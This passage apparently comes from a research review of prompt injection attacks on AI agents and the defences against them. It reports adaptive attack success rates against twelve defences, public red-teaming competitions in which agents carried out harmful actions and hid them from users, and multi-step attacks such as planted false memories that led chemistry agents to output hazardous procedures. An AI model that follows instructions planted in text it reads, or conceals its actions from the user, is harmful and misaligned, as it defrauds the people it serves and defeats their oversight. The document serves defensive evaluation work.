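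A formal guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions are true and the code has no mistakes. CaMeL formally guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the plan, but this guarantee doesn't cover false values, such as those in Choi and colleagues' data injections.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences. Each of their automated attacks proposed texts, scored the agent's responses, revised the most promising texts and repeated the process. The search program they used on AgentDojo had up to 800 tries per scenario.

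The first nine rows of the table come from AgentDojo. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the row for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. The last four rows come from other tests. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from getting forbidden content, so they aren't defences against injection.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attacks (% successful) | Adaptive attacks (% successful) | Legitimate tasks completed (%) |
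|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 100 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | 28 | 99 | 75 |
| Repeating the user's request | Prompt wording | 21 | 95 | 73 |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 5 | 96 | 73 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15 | 90 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26 | 94 | 72 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0 | 71 | 39 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28 | 90 | 59 |
| MELON | Secret check | 0 | 89 | 58 |
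| StruQ | Training | near 0 | 100 | |
| Data Sentinel | Secret check | near 0 | 100 | |
| RPO | Prompt wording | | 98 | |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | | 100 | |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign's was 2 percent, and it also had the best balance of security and usefulness against AgentDyn's fixed attacks.

For the AgentDojo rows, the adaptive column gives the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one text that worked. Spotlighting's 99% is therefore not the share of individual emails that would fool the agent. Successful searches took a median of only 14 tries with spotlighting, compared with 13 with no defence. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it.

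More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded on 69 percent, while at least one person succeeded on each. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75 percent.

Some of these attackers had help that the stranger wouldn't get. For example, the search program used to attack the filters had access to each filter's confidence that a text was malicious. Nasr and colleagues also seem to have tested only the form of spotlighting that puts symbols around outside text, which was the weakest of the three forms in Hines and colleagues' experiments. Nasr and colleagues left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, the setting closest to Maya's work, because they considered those tasks less realistic.

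*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that frontier models are still vulnerable to injections found by a group of agents that search together and share notes. More capable models were better at this joint search, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

### What public competitions found

In the competition behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 percent. Indirect injections succeeded more often than direct requests. They obtained confidential information 29.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.8 percent for direct requests. Both rates are well above the overall figure, so they probably leave out many of the failed attempts.

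Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an indirect prompt injection competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attempt usually had to make the agent both carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a difficult science test, but the attack success rate against Kimi K2 was 4.8 percent. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more. When they replayed successful attacks, 16 percent worked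 against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates count an attack as successful only if the agent also hides the harmful action, so they understate the risk to someone like Maya, whose agent could set up a monthly transfer and openly tell her about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but hid it well enough to count in only about half of those.

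The same model can also get very different scores. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent of the time with a hundred. The tasks and attackers differ from those in the competition, but much of the gap between 0.5 and 63 percent comes from the number of attempts.

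### Attacks that build up over many steps

These competitions and searches mostly tested a single planted text. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) tests attacks that unfold over a longer task. The agents tested help with chemistry and materials research by searching the literature, proposing substances and assessing ways to make them. An attack counts as successful only if the agent's final answer contains a complete procedure for making something hazardous.

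The researchers ran each of the benchmark's 432 tasks on four models with no added defence. In every attack except the direct request, a second model wrote each new message or false record after reading the agent's latest response.

| Attack | Where the attacker writes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once, directly | User's message | 28.9 |
| Redirecting the task over later turns | User's messages | 18.2 |
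| Leading the agent through a chain of tools | Tool chain | 32.3 |
| Shifting the objective gradually | Tool results | 29.2 |
| Adding a competing instruction | Tool results | 21.1 |
| Planting a false memory | Memory | 35.4 |

Overall, 25.6 percent of runs ended with a hazardous procedure. The rate was 8.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and over 35 percent for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Rewriting the task over later turns worked less often than asking directly. Source labels wouldn't stop either attack, because the harmful request comes from the user. The labels are more relevant to the last three rows, where outside text changes the agent's goal.

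General defences helped a little on those three attacks. Spotlighting cut their success rate from 25.9 to 22.5 percent, repeating the user's request cut it to 20.4, and an injection filter cut it to 19.1. Filtering the tool results was more effective, cutting the success rate of the two tool-result attacks from 24.6 to 15.0 percent. Checks on the substance were the most effective. A registry of known hazards cut the rate for all six attacks from 25.6 to 9.2 percent, and a check on proposed substances cut it to 11.0.

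The registry had an advantage because every task involved an already known hazard. Yao and colleagues don't report how much harmless work each defence blocked in these runs. Their attacker adapted to the agent's answers but wasn't given a description of the defence. An attacker who studied the registry might find a way round it.

### Adaptive tests of rules enforced in code

Nasr and colleagues didn't attack CaMeL or other systems that plan before reading outside text. Their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios because the planted text couldn't change the plan. They recommend testing such systems on tasks where the right steps depend on what the agent reads, which are also the tasks these systems have the most trouble completing.

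Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack on the model that writes Progent's list of permitted tool calls. They targeted this model because it can extend the list after reading tool results. The test used part of AgentDojo and a small agent model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Without Progent, the standard attack succeeded in 25.8 percent of trials. Progent cut this to 4.2 percent, and the adaptive attack succeeded in only 2.6 percent. Progent's developers had reported similar rates, between about 0.5 and 4.2 percent, for their own adaptive attacks.

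This evidence is encouraging but limited. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one attack by hand and didn't improve it through repeated search. They suspect that making the request sound harmless to Progent also made it less persuasive to the agent. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and its authors work for a company that builds this kind of security product.

Controls modelled on CaMeL and Progent gave worse results in *INFUSE* (2026), which tested them on agents that work through a command shell. Neither control clearly reduced attack success, and the one modelled on Progent cut the agents' utility by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models with utility measurements. Rules about which tools an agent may call probably have less effect in a shell, where a single command can do almost anything. The researchers limit their conclusion to their own versions of the two systems.

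Several of the 2026 proposals report no results against adaptive attackers. Shavit says he didn't test attacks designed against the intent-graph audit or its reviewing model. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) proposes tracking the origin of everything an always-on agent creates, but says nobody has yet deployed this defence or tested it against an adaptive attacker.

### The four approaches side by side

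The table includes at least one example of each approach. The figures for Meta SecAlign come from Nasr and colleagues, those for GPT-5-Mini from Guo and colleagues' paid attackers, and those for CaMeL and Progent from Narisetty and colleagues, who cite CaMeL's developers. Progent is grouped with the action checks because its permissions start from the user's request. Blank cells mean these sources have no comparable figure.

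| Approach and example | What has to be trustworthy | What it guarantees | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed without and with it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources: Meta SecAlign | The model's judgement | Nothing | 96% of scenarios | 57%, 73% | |
| Ranking sources: GPT-5-Mini after training | The model's judgement | Nothing | 11.7% of tasks | | |
| Labels in code: CaMeL | The request, planner, tools, labels and policies | Outside text can't add a step to the plan | | 84%, 77% | 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens |
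| Checking actions: Progent | The request and the model that writes the permissions | Code blocks any call outside the current permissions | 2.6% of trials | 45%, 27% | About 15 times as many model calls |
| Limiting damage: caps in the payment system | The payment system and whoever sets the caps | Losses stay below the cap | | | |

We can't rank the approaches by these percentages, because the tasks, models and attackers all differ. Meta SecAlign was tested against a program that had hundreds of tries per scenario, while Progent was tested against one prepared text. CaMeL's blank cell doesn't mean that adaptive attacks fail against it. Foerster and colleagues' branch steering fooled a similar system for operating a computer, but that result doesn't show how well CaMeL would resist it on these tasks. The caps should be judged by how many euros Maya's company lost and how many legitimate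 payments they delayed, rather than by attack success.

### Worst cases and everyday risk

Developers can fairly argue that these tests exaggerate everyday risk. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger attacking an agent in everyday use would know neither. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. This claim is slightly too strong, because more skilled attackers might do better and the rates exclude harmful actions that the agent revealed. Still, a defence that stops only crude attacks can prevent many losses if most attackers are crude, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for this.

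Security researchers argue that attackers choose which attacks to send, so someone who has found a text that works has no reason to go back to average ones. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks, at least half of those that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked on the same model again. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model.

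Suppose 10,000 companies use the same assistant as Maya. If the stranger sends each of them an untested email with a 0.5 percent chance of success, about 50 companies lose money. If the stranger first finds a text that works half the time, about 5,000 companies lose money. The second number is probably too high, because the replays used identical conversations and real offices differ. But this risk is why a low average success rate doesn't reassure security researchers.

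The two sides are partly estimating different things. An insurer covering all 10,000 companies needs to estimate the average loss, which depends on how many attackers bother to search. Maya's company also needs to know what a determined attacker could do to it, so that it can decide how low to set its payment caps.

### A test that could decide between combinations

A company can combine four defences: a trained model, labels in code, an action check and payment limits. Each can be on or off, which gives 16 combinations to test, including no defence. All the tests should use the same tasks and the same agent model, apart from the training being tested.

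*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) has part of the design needed to test defences against adaptive attackers. It compares seven defences on the same 90 cases, with and without attacks, including attacks that tamper with the user's task. However, its rewriting step optimises attacks to avoid a detection probe rather than to succeed against each defence. *AutoDojo* adds a useful rule by allowing every attack method the same number of trials against the agent.

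A deciding test would need the following:

- The tasks should include some in which the agent must read a document before it can choose its next step, as well as work that passes through memory and several agents.
- Attackers should know the whole combination and start a fresh search against each one. They should try to forge labels, mislead the person who approves payments, and reach their goal using only permitted actions.
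- Automated attackers should get 1, 10 and 100 tries per scenario, with separate results for each. Human attackers should then take on the combinations that survive.
- Researchers should record the money lost, the legitimate tasks completed, the questions put to the user, and the added time and computing cost.

Tests should also include some harmless planted goals, such as adding an unnecessary line to a report. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* recommends this because a model may refuse a harmful goal only because it recognises the harm, and would still follow a harmless instruction from a stranger.

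The results would show what each defence adds to the others. If removing the action check left losses unchanged and let the assistant finish more invoices, Maya's company could do without the check. If the trained model made no difference when labels and caps were in place, the company could choose its model for other reasons. The results might vary by task, since labels could be enough for routine invoices but fail on disputed ones.

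A combination would have to resist every attack in 300 independent scenarios to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 1 percent of scenarios are vulnerable to a given attacker (3/300 = 1 percent). Testing 16 combinations with 100 tries per scenario would take as many as 480,000 attempts, well above the total in the 2026 competition. A program could make most of these attempts, so that human attackers could concentrate on the few combinations that still looked secure.
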